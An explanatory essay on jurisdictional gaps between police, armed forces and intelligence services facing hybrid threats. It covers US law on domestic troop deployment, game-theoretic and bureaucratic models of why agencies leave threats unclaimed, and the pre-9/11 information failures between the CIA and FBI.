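# Jurisdictional gaps between police, military and intelligence agencies facing hybrid threats

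## How states divide security work among police, armed forces and intelligence services

Most states split the job of protecting people among three kinds of agency. Police forces deal with crime, armed forces deal with foreign enemies, and intelligence services gather information in secret. Each agency has a mandate, meaning the set of threats, places and methods that law or orders assign to it. This arrangement copes well with a burglary or an invading army but badly with a hybrid threat, which mixes features of crime, war and espionage and so fits no single agency's mandate. Examples include a drug cartel with armoured trucks and a hacking group that steals money and also does favours for a government. A jurisdictional gap is the space between mandates where such a threat can continue without any agency stopping it.

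### What each agency does, and what it may not do

Police officers investigate crimes and gather evidence for trial. They have broad powers to stop cars, search houses and arrest suspects, but each step needs a legal ground and often a judge's warrant. The evidence must hold up in court, where the defence can examine and challenge it. Police powers also end at the national border, and in the United States often at a state or county line, because the Constitution leaves general policing to the states.

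In war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters for belonging to the other side, without a warrant or proof of a crime. This is reasonable in combat but would be alarming if applied to criminal suspects, so most democracies let their armed forces act at home only in emergencies or in support of civilian authorities. Germany's constitution sets such limits.

Intelligence services recruit informants, intercept messages and report what they learn to the government. They also do analysis, counterintelligence (work against other countries' spies) and covert action (secret operations to influence events), as Sorley explains in *The Central Intelligence Agency*, an overview of the main US foreign intelligence service. They give presidents or ministers judgements that may be only probable. Most of these services cannot arrest anyone. Britain's domestic service, MI5, relies on the police to make arrests.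 The FBI is an exception because it is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service.

These working habits make it hard for agencies to pass cases to one another. An intercepted phone call is most useful to an intelligence officer while the callers do not know about the interception, but a prosecutor needs to play it in court.

### Four questions that sort threats

Officials decide which agency should handle a threat by asking where it happens, who is behind it, how much harm it does and what it takes to stop it. The answers usually point to the same agency. A burglary happens inside the country, is committed by a private person, harms one household and can be handled by two officers, so it falls to the police. An armoured division invading from abroad acts for a state, can harm the whole country and takes military force to stop, so it falls to the armed forces.

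Suppose a foreign intelligence officer uses a messaging app to pay a young man to burn down a warehouse. The location and the damage make the fire a matter for the local police, but the officer's role makes it a matter for counterintelligence. Forty such fires in a year would begin to look like a concern for the defence ministry, though no single fire would. Detectives may need weeks to learn who paid the man, and may then find that the case belonged to another agency from the first night.

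Lawmakers seldom put the four questions in one place, but Section 12406 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, comes close. It lets the president take control of a state's National Guard, part-time soldiers who normally answer to a governor, in three situations. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) quotes them. The first is an invasion by a foreign nation or the danger of one, the second is a rebellion against the federal government or the danger of one, and the third is when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Invasion depends on who and where, rebellion mostly on how much harm, and the last condition on means.

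The U.S. Code's *Coordination for National Security* defines a "transnational threat" as cross-border activity that endangers national security, such as international terrorism, drug trafficking, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or organised crime. Rather than make one agency responsible for these threats, Congress asked for better coordination, including information sharing between law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

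### Why lawmakers drew the lines

The divisions between police, armed forces and intelligence services protect citizens from their own government, and lawmakers mostly drew them after something had gone wrong. The US Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* traces the American distrust of soldiers as policemen back to England. King Charles I, preparing an expedition to France, lodged troops in private homes along the southern coast. Riots followed, and commissioners tried soldiers and civilians under martial law. Parliament obtained the Petition of Right of 1628, which outlawed both practices. In the next century British troops policed a resentful Boston, and the Declaration of Independence lists standing armies in peacetime among the colonists' grievances.

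The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which now shields protesters from soldiers, began in good part as a way to take soldiers' protection away from Black voters in the South. (A posse comitatus is the body of citizens whom a sheriff can call on for help.) After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and enforced federal law there. During the 1876 presidential election, they stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that former slaves could vote. Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, won narrowly after disputed results in those three states, and Southern Democrats set out to remove the troops. Representative William Kimmel of Maryland, who introduced the bill, warned that a president could provoke resistance and then "in the name of order substitute his will for law". Judge Charles Breyer recounts this history in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), a case in the U.S. District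 Court for the Northern District of California, and adds that much of the fight over the bill was about Black voting rights in the South.

The U.S. Posse Comitatus Act, codified as *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), sets a fine or up to two years in prison for anyone who wilfully uses those services to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it. Courts look for any of three things: civilian police making "direct active use" of military investigators, military involvement that "pervades" the civilian operation, or soldiers exercising regulatory, prescriptive or compulsory power over citizens. The Army may therefore lend the police equipment or pass on information, but without such authorisation soldiers may not search a car or arrest its driver.

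The US Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military in law enforcement, has many exceptions. The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against a rebellion or to enforce federal authority, and Congress has given the Coast Guard its own police powers. Prosecutors have hardly ever used the Posse Comitatus Act, and the Congressional Research Service attributes compliance mainly to the military's self-restraint.

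In June 2025, President Donald Trump's administration sent about 4,000 National Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. The troops' training slides listed twelve police tasks that the Posse Comitatus Act prohibits, but instructors told them orally that four of these (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) fell under a constitutional exception. An Army representative coached federal agencies to request "protection" instead of "security", and to write "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". US District Judge Charles Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the deployment broke the Act. The government's appeal was still pending that December, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025).

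Other judges questioned whether the call-up itself was legal. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a preliminary ruling about Guard soldiers in Chicago, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority concluded that "regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military. Under that reading, the president must first have legal authority to enforce the law with regular soldiers, which the justices called "exceptional", and must then find those soldiers unable to do it. On 23 October 2026, a federal appeals court held that the Los Angeles call-up was probably illegal too, though Somin notes that the deployment had ended months earlier.

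Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome in the Chicago case, worried that the ruling might leave a gap. In his example, a mob is about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia, the police and court officers are too few to hold it off, and the regular military is too far away to arrive in time. The president presumably could not call up the Guard under section 12406. The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because the ruling, as Kavanaugh notes, does not address the Insurrection Act, and a governor could send the same soldiers on state orders.

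The boundary between military and police work in the United States is still changing. National Guard missions against crime continue in Memphis and New Orleans, where friendly governors keep the soldiers under state control and so outside the Posse Comitatus Act. In Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026), panellists described the Act's exceptions as something of a wild west. In August 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that gives troops wider power to detain migrants near certain parts of the southern border, according to CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing* (2026). In *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* (2026), the former Pentagon lawyer Chris Mirasola argues that the opinion has no basis in the statute or the case law.

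The legal separation of intelligence work from policing is more recent. When Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, some members feared an American Gestapo, and the law denied the new agency any "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions", a ban that is still in force. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford set up in 1975, quoted that wording and concluded that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

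President Ford set up a commission after public charges that the CIA had spied on American citizens on a large scale, kept files on them and singled out people who disagreed with government policy. A Senate committee under Frank Church examined the whole intelligence system. In *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the committee found that agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected personal and political details of no legitimate interest to the government. CIA officers had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States over twenty years, and Army intelligence had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. The committee wrote of "tactics unworthy of a democracy". Congress tightened the rules, partly through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. According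 to Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019), surveillance of citizens went from routine to exceptional.

A single agency with every power would be responsible for every threat, but the senators had just described abuses by several agencies with much less power. Any proposal to close a gap by merging mandates has to address those findings.

### Four kinds of gap, and one smuggling boat

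Mandates that lawmakers keep apart on purpose will have spaces between them. The spaces come in four kinds:

- an authority gap, where no agency has the legal power to act;
- a duty gap, where several agencies may act but none has to;
- an information gap, where the agency that could act does not know, and the one that knows cannot act or does not tell;
- a capacity gap, where the agency with the power lacks the people, skills or equipment.

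Overlap means that two or more agencies hold the same mandate. It can be useful because one agency can back up another. It can also cause rivalry, or create a duty gap when each agency waits for the other to act.

In a hypothetical case, four men with rifles load a fast boat with cocaine in a foreign port and set off at night for Florida. The criteria for assigning security work conflict here, because the men are criminals, but they are on the open sea and the nearest vessel able to stop them is a warship.

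A CIA officer hears about the boat trip first, from an informant in the port. The CIA cannot arrest anybody, and a warning that gives the port and the night might expose the informant. The report goes into a classified system that no Coast Guard watch officer reads, so the information gap exists before the boat leaves the dock. A version of the report with the source removed would close the gap, but nobody is responsible for writing one.

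The next morning, a Navy destroyer is the first to detect the boat, picking it up on radar far out at sea. The destroyer's crew could sink it in minutes, but they are not at war with the men on board and are not allowed to police them either. The Posse Comitatus Act probably applies only inside the United States, but a companion statute, section 275 of Title 10, reaches further. According to a legal summary in the records of the Oregon Legislature, section 275 requires the Secretary of Defense to forbid service members to take a direct part in a search, seizure or arrest unless another law allows it. The destroyer's captain therefore calls the Coast Guard, which is not bound by the Act.

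On the high seas, a vessel is mainly under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and boarding it normally requires that country's consent. If an American cutter reaches a foreign-registered boat on a Sunday and nobody in the right ministry answers the phone, no American agency may board until someone there gives consent. Because the gap is in legal authority, more ships would not help, but a standing agreement with the flag state would.

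A duty gap arises when several agencies have the power to act but no order says which of them must. Suppose a cutter loses a boat in a storm after dark, and a radar operator finds it again in American waters. The Coast Guard, federal customs officers and the county sheriff can all stop the boat, and all three get the alert. Each duty officer is busy and sees that the other two agencies were also alerted, so nobody moves for forty minutes. One line in a standing instruction saying which agency responds would close the gap.

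The sheriff's deputies eventually respond because the boat is heading for their beach. They have full power of arrest, but they face a capacity gap because the smugglers have rifles and a faster boat, while the deputies have only pistols. So they hang back and report the smugglers' position by radio. A Coast Guard helicopter crew shoots out the smugglers' engines half a mile from shore, and a boarding team arrests the four men.

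## Why agencies leave some threats unclaimed

Many economists have assumed that officials want bigger budgets. If so, agencies should race to claim a new threat, since it is a good reason to ask for money, and it is odd that three of them left the smugglers' boat alone for forty minutes. Agencies do sometimes compete in this way. In the 1950s the US Army and the US Air Force each developed a medium-range missile, the Jupiter and the Thor, which one general thought about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) gives the pair as an example of military services expanding beyond what elected leaders intended.

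Agencies sometimes turn work away. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for many years before it changed its mind. Gersen (2011) cites both cases in *Designing Agencies*, a survey of research on how legislatures set up government bodies, and reports that the evidence for empire-building by agencies is mixed. Gersen adds that researchers mostly agree they do not know what a typical agency is trying to maximise.

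### The price of a new task

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of US government agencies. He argued that agency heads care about autonomy, the freedom to run their organisation without interference from rivals and overseers, and will often give up money to keep it. A task far from the agency's core mission threatens that freedom. The staff have not trained for it, new committees start asking questions, and other agencies complain that the agency is intruding on their territory. If the work goes badly, the agency takes the blame for a task it never wanted.

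According to Wilson, an unclaimed task can be attractive to an agency if it resembles the agency's existing work and no rival works in a neighbouring field. A hybrid threat usually meets neither condition, because it looks like another agency's kind of work and borders on the responsibilities of two or three others. An agency that cannot refuse such a task outright can accept it formally and assign it to a small office with no prospects.

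Promotion criteria also discourage staff from taking on unclaimed threats. If a police force promotes detectives for convictions, a detective who spends a year on arson cases that end up with the counterintelligence service has little to show for the year, so ambitious detectives may avoid such cases even if nobody forbids the work. The political scientist Amy Zegart lists poorly designed promotion incentives among the reasons the CIA and the FBI adapted so slowly to terrorism before September 2001.

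### Underlap and the regulatory commons

The agencies Wilson describes decline work that they could lawfully do. In other cases the problem is the law itself. Gersen classifies such statutes by whether they give a task to one agency or several, and whether they cover the whole field or only part of it. A task given to several agencies produces overlap, and a part of the field given to no agency is an "underlap", or authority gap.

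A gap between agencies' jurisdictions may be deliberate. Gersen suggests that Congress might leave a boundary vague so that agencies build expertise and compete to claim the disputed area. One drawback is a race to be first, which rewards speed over competence. Another is that, if Wilson is right, a vague boundary attracts only agencies that want to grow. An agency that doesn't can read the same law as permission to stay out.

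When it is unclear whether agencies share authority, courts tend to assign it to one. In a case about air quality on offshore oil rigs, for example, a federal appeals court held that the Secretary of the Interior had sole authority, rather than sharing it with the Environmental Protection Agency. Citizens then know whom to complain to, but, as Gersen notes, Congress finds it harder to use a second agency as a backup or a competitor.

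Even where the law is clear, an agency may gain nothing by acting. The legal scholar William Buzbee (2003) called this situation a "regulatory commons", after the shared pasture that herders overgraze because the damage falls on everyone. Each agency in a regulatory commons does too little because the credit for success is spread thinly.

Buzbee gives three reasons why regulators fail to act, and they also apply to policing. Officials are unlikely to be blamed for the status quo, they cannot control one another, and one official's actions may fail because of another's. Suppose a gang steals two or three tractors a month in each of six counties. No voter blames any one sheriff for the total. A sheriff who takes on the gang pays for the whole investigation, while the other five counties get most of the benefit. That sheriff also cannot give orders to the other five, and a clumsy arrest in the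 next county could ruin months of work. The thefts can go on for years even if all six sheriffs know about the gang and have full power to arrest its members.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sheriffs hold back partly because each gains little by acting. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed that agencies may hold back even when each would willingly do the job alone. He linked the problem to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had found in experiments on emergencies, where a bystander was less likely to help when others were present.

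Each of n agencies decides, simultaneously and without communicating, whether to act against a threat. If at least one acts, every agency gets a benefit b, but acting reduces an agency's own payoff by c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. An agency on its own would therefore always act. When there are several, each should act if no other agency will and wait if another will.

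The ideal outcome is for exactly one agency to act, but there are n ways of arranging that and no means of choosing among them. If the agencies are identical and cannot coordinate, game theorists look instead for a probability of staying out, q, that all of them share and none has a reason to change. At that probability, acting and waiting must be equally good:

- An agency that acts gets b − c for certain.
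- An agency that waits gets b unless all n − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). On average it gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
- The two are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
- The chance that all n agencies stay out is q^n, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If responding to a threat costs an agency one fifth of the benefit, two agencies will each stay out 20% of the time, and the threat will go unanswered 4% of the time. With five agencies, each stays out 67% of the time, and the threat goes unanswered about 13% of the time, because the extra agencies don't make up for each one being less likely to act. As the number of agencies grows, the chance that none responds approaches 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

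The burden of acting relative to the benefit matters more than the number of agencies. With five agencies, the chance that none of them acts is about 2% if the burden is 5% of the benefit, and 42% if it is half the benefit. In the model, agencies are therefore most likely to leave a threat unclaimed when it looks minor at first, such as a single warehouse fire that might be ordinary arson.

Unlike the agencies in the model, real agencies can telephone one another, and their superiors can order one of them to go, which removes the dilemma. Being able to watch one another helps less. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) studies players who can see what the others do. They must decide how long to wait in the hope that somebody else goes first, though every minute of waiting leaves them worse off. Three duty officers looking at the same radar alert face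 much the same decision.

Agencies are also unequal, and one will often bear more of the blame for a failure, which raises its benefit from acting. Suppose one of two agencies has twice as much to lose, so its ratio of cost to benefit is 10% while the other's is still 20%. The chance that nobody acts falls from 4% to 2%. But under the same equations, the agency with more to lose stays out 20% of the time and the other only 10%. This is because each agency's probability of acting must keep the other undecided, and an agency with a lot at stake is undecided only if its partner is very likely to act.

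In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) found it hard to believe the theoretical prediction that people with the highest cost of acting are the most likely to act. If three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the theory predicts that the non-swimmers are more likely to attempt a rescue. Diekmann tested the prediction on 328 students in Mannheim, who played for small sums of money. In one version, two players each won 100 points if at least one of them acted, and acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50. In theory, the low-cost player should have stayed out 50% of the time and the high-cost player 10%. Instead, 5% of the low-cost players and 81% of the high-cost players stayed out. People seem to have relied on whoever was best placed to act.

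This is encouraging for anyone who wants to close a gap by making one agency answerable, but less so when more agencies are involved. In groups of five, a player with a slightly lower cost than the rest (40 points against 50) stayed out 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as players in a group of equals. The advantage was small, so this was not a strong test, but a modest difference in blame may not be enough to get one agency to act when many others could.

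When equal players each faced a cost of half the benefit, 39% stayed out in pairs and 72% in groups of five. If they chose independently, nobody would act in about 15% of the pairs and 19% of the groups of five, compared with 25% and 42% under the formula. The students acted more often than the formula predicts, and group size made less difference. Large groups that overcome the problem are not hard to find, according to *Let George Do It*, another paper on the game. The 13% for five agencies is therefore best read as a warning that the risk of inaction rises with the number of agencies, not as a rate to expect in a real government.

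The risk of blame can also discourage officers from acting. An officer who oversteps a legal limit may face a prosecutor or disciplinary board alone, while an officer who waits shares the blame with everyone else who waited. The Posse Comitatus Act, for instance, punishes overstepping, but there is no matching penalty for leaving a case to another agency. An unclear mandate therefore makes acting riskier for the officer, even if a court would later have approved.

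### Whether a second agency helps

Overlap can also make a system safer, which is why engineers duplicate parts. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Public Administration Review* for doing the same in government. His article opens with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

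If each of n agencies independently misses a threat with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is p^n. Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau admitting that complete safety may be too expensive. But each added agency costs about the same as the last, while the chance of failure shrinks by the same factor every time.

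The two columns below compare a 20% chance of missing with a volunteer's dilemma in which the cost of volunteering is 20% of the benefit.

| Number of agencies | Chance that all miss the threat, if misses are independent | Chance that nobody acts in the volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 13% |
| 10 | almost zero | 17% |

The columns agree only at two agencies because they describe different failures. Landau's agencies miss threats by accident, when an analyst overlooks a report or a radar is down for repair. Diekmann's agencies see the threat but hope another agency will deal with it. Adding agencies protects against accidents but also encourages each agency to leave the threat to the others.

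Independence is a strong assumption too. Suppose every agency reads the same intelligence feed, and the feed contains nothing about 10% of threats. If each agency still misses 20% of threats overall, two agencies will both miss about 11%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Adding more agencies cannot bring the figure below 10%.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) replied to the engineering argument with a model in which agencies choose how hard to work. A government decides how many agencies to put on a task, knowing that they may not share its goals and that each will take account of the others. Whether a second agency helps depends on what the agencies want. For example, a coastguard that cares about stopping smugglers as much as ministers do will work hard alone, because nobody else will do the job. If the navy is given the same job, each can leave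 some of the patrols to the other, and together they may catch fewer boats than the coastguard did alone. If the coastguard cares little about smugglers, it has less effort to cut back, and a second agency is more likely to bring the result closer to what ministers want. In Ting's model, ministers may not need the second agency if they can threaten to take the job away from the first.

There is less evidence from the field than theory. After the attacks of September 2001, US officials hurried to add guards at nuclear plants, and the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could mean less security. A larger force can introduce new faults that bring down the whole system, guards may shirk because they count on their colleagues, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the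 Job*, added other concerns, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and found some support for these in interviews with guards at US plants. But Bunn also observed, as Sagan had accepted, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards are useless.

### What each theory predicts

More than one of these theories can be true of the same failure, but an investigator who has the files can often tell which fits best, because each cause leaves different evidence.

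| Theory | Kind of gap | What the files should contain | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson: autonomy | Duty or capacity | The best-placed agency knew of the threat but called it someone else's work, or gave it to a neglected office | A unit or agency with this threat as its core mission |
| Gersen: underlap | Authority | Lawyers concluded that no statute covered the case | A new law |
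| Buzbee: regulatory commons | Duty | Many agencies knew for years, and no official stood to lose a job over it | One body that answers for the total harm |
| Diekmann: volunteer's dilemma | Duty | Several agencies had the alert and the power, and each assumed that another was acting | An order naming one of them |
| Landau: too little redundancy | Information | Only one agency was looking, or all of them relied on one source | More agencies with separate sources |
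| Ting: slackening | Duty | Effort fell after another agency received the same task | Fewer agencies, and a real threat of losing the job |

Some of these remedies work against each other. After a failure, governments often add an agency or give an existing one a new mission. This is sensible if the threat got past tired staff at the only agency watching for it. But if five agencies were watching and each was waiting for the others to act, adding a sixth makes the problem slightly worse. Putting all their staff in one joint centre lets them see who is acting, but it may also leave them all relying on the same information.

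## Foreign and domestic intelligence in the United States before September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. By then, the CIA had had the full names of two of the hijackers in its files for about eighteen months, along with reports that one held a US visa and the other had flown to Los Angeles. Official investigators later reviewed the agencies' cables and emails, so it is possible to trace who received the two names and where they stopped being passed on.

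### A line at the border

Before the September 2001 attacks, the CIA recruited informants and followed suspects in other countries, and the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepted foreign communications. Inside the United States, the FBI was responsible for fighting terrorism, which it did by building criminal cases. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, says FBI agents told the commission that they had no cruise missiles and declared war by indicting someone.

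Criminal investigation and prosecution worked well after a crime. When a truck bomb killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993, agents traced the van within days and arrested the man who had rented it when he came back for his $400 deposit. The 9/11 Commission thought the convictions that followed did some harm, because they led officials to believe that the courts could cope with terrorism. A trial decides whether the defendants are guilty, and it doesn't require anyone to work out who trained them or who might attack next.

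The FBI's 56 field offices mostly set their own priorities, and managers measured performance by arrests and convictions. In 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents assigned to drug enforcement as to counterterrorism. To avoid duplication, it put a single "office of origin" in charge of each major investigation. The New York office led the bin Laden investigation, so most of what the FBI knew about al-Qaeda stayed there. Naming one office prevented a volunteer's dilemma, in which each office waits for another to act, but it also gave the other 55 a reason to work on cases that would earn them credit.

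The CIA divided its work by region. One of its officials compared this to zone defence in basketball, where each player guards an area, and the FBI's method to man-to-man defence, where each player guards one opponent. A suspect who left Malaysia became a matter for another CIA station, and one who reached California became a matter for the FBI. Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), a book on the two agencies, points out that nobody was clearly responsible for suspects as they moved between the United States and other countries.

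Senior officials had the same blind spot. In the summer of 2001 the CIA was receiving so many reports of a coming al-Qaeda attack that its director, George Tenet, said "the system was blinking red". American embassies tightened security and warships left port in Bahrain. On 5 July the White House counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, called in the domestic agencies, including the immigration service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Attendees recalled being told not to share the information, though one White House official remembered the instruction as less strict. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to field offices but never got one. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* concluded that the foreign agencies were watching for attacks abroad, the domestic agencies were waiting for signs of cells already at home, and "no one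 was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets".

### How a rule about wiretaps became "the wall"

*Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a monograph by a member of the Commission's staff, describes the different legal tools the FBI had for criminal and intelligence work. To tap a suspect's phone in a criminal case, agents needed an ordinary warrant, which requires evidence of a crime. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), they could instead go to a special court that hears only the government's side. They had to show probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe) that the target was a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a foreign terrorist group. A senior official also had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence.

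One worry was that an agent without enough evidence for a criminal wiretap might get an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and hand the recordings to a prosecutor. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re Sealed Case* (2002) traces the courts' answer to a case that did not involve FISA, because the government had bugged Truong Dinh Hung without a warrant before the Act existed. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the government could act without a warrant only while its reasons were "primarily" foreign intelligence. Once it was mainly preparing a prosecution, it needed one.

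Other courts then applied this "primary purpose" test to FISA surveillance, even though a judge approves FISA surveillance in advance. One appeals court wrote in 1991 that investigating crime "cannot be the primary purpose" of a FISA tap. Another had earlier declined to distinguish so finely between criminal and intelligence investigations, since terrorism is by definition a crime. The Justice Department took the cautious view that prosecutors could hear about FISA material but could not direct or control its collection.

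For years the FBI and prosecutors managed their contacts during intelligence investigations informally. In 1994 the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. FBI agents had talked to prosecutors many times during the investigation. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, the Justice Department lawyers who took the FBI's warrant applications to the FISA court, feared that a judge would consider these conversations a misuse of the warrants and that Ames might go free.

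In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures requiring the FBI to notify the Justice Department's Criminal Division when facts "reasonably indicate" a significant federal crime, according to *"Primary Purpose" and the Sharing of Intelligence Information*, a chapter of a later review by the department. The procedures also required both the FBI and the Criminal Division to ensure that prosecutors' advice did not result in "either the fact or the appearance" of prosecutors running an intelligence investigation.

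The 1995 procedures' limits on prosecutors directing intelligence investigations soon overrode their provisions for sharing information. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review took sole control of passing FISA material to prosecutors, which the procedures did not provide for, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it lost that control. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. The procedures covered only contacts between agents and prosecutors, but agents came to believe that the FBI's intelligence agents could not share FISA material with its criminal agents either. Some extended the ban to all intelligence, whether or not it came from FISA. The NSA began marking its bin Laden reports with a warning that criminal investigators could see them only with prior approval. These restrictions came to be called "the wall".

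In July 2001, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *FBI Intelligence Investigations* that fear of how a court might apply the primary-purpose test was limiting cooperation. It also found that the FBI and the Criminal Division interpreted the 1995 procedures differently.

### Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar

Late in 1999 the NSA analysed communications about a "Khalid", a "Nawaf" and a "Salem", and its analysts suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the NSA could have worked out from its own database that Nawaf's surname was probably al-Hazmi. State Department files would then have shown that he and Khalid had obtained US visas in the same Saudi city on almost the same day. But the NSA saw itself as a service to agencies such as the CIA and "waited to be asked", and nobody asked.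 This was a duty gap, because the NSA was allowed to look but had not been instructed to.

In early January 2000 the CIA watched Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi meet other al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. It photographed Mihdhar and learned his full name, his passport number and that he had a multiple-entry US visa. On 8 January the two men flew to Bangkok with a third man. The CIA's urgent message took longer to arrive than their flight, which lasted about two hours. On 12 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that the surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was still continuing. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January.

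An immigration inspector could have turned Mihdhar away if the CIA had put him on the State Department's watchlist, and the FBI could have followed him if it had known about his visa. Neither had the information, and responsibility for sharing it was unclear. CIA officers had no training or settled routine for watchlisting, and one employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to do it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) describes a draft report that would have given the FBI the visa details, and a CIA cable stating that the FBI already had them. The Commission found that the FBI had not received them.

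In March a cable from Bangkok reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened it, but none of them acted. Unlike FBI agents, CIA desk officers did not follow a case from beginning to end, and the one who had handled the Malaysian operation had moved on to other work. The two men settled in San Diego under their real names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. They had many contacts with an FBI informant, whose handler later told Congress that the CIA's information "would have made a huge difference". The FBI had the power to investigate the two men and an informant who knew them, but without the CIA's information it had no reason to ask about them.

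Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June 2000. That October al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS *Cole* in a Yemeni harbour, killing seventeen sailors, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. In January 2001 an informant shared by the FBI and the CIA identified Khallad, a bin Laden aide who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This tied Mihdhar to a murder case. But the informant spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent present did not speak his languages. The CIA officer, although a friend of the agent, usually did not translate, and the CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the agent could not see. CIA leaders later testified that the FBI had had access to the identification from the start, but the Commission concluded from the documents that this was wrong.

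In May, with warnings of an attack multiplying, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the old cables. He saw the visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad, and decided that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about Malaysia and did not ask his FBI colleagues whether any of these men were in the United States. Agencies often exchange staff to close information gaps, but here the gap remained even though the man with the information was working in the FBI's offices.

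On 11 June an FBI analyst, "Jane", and a CIA analyst showed the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the FBI agents in New York working on the *Cole* case. The agents asked why anyone had been following these people. Jane had read NSA reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but they carried the warning about criminal investigators, so she said nothing about them. The reports connected Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that the same New York agents had discovered in an earlier case. The CIA analyst knew about the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and Khallad. He later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have offered the answers if he knew them. Mihdhar received a new US visa on 13 June and flew into New York on 4 July.

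The search restarted when John asked "Mary", an FBI analyst working at the CIA's bin Laden unit, to go through the Malaysian material again in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight, and the next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. By 24 August both names were on the watchlist. The FBI now had both the information and the power to act, less than three weeks before the attacks.

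Jane's request that the New York office look for Mihdhar went out on 28 August, marked "Routine", which gave the office thirty days. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to help, but Jane replied that the wall barred him from taking part because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* investigation, and the NSA had already approved giving him its information, so the FBI had acted on a gap in authority that did not exist in law.

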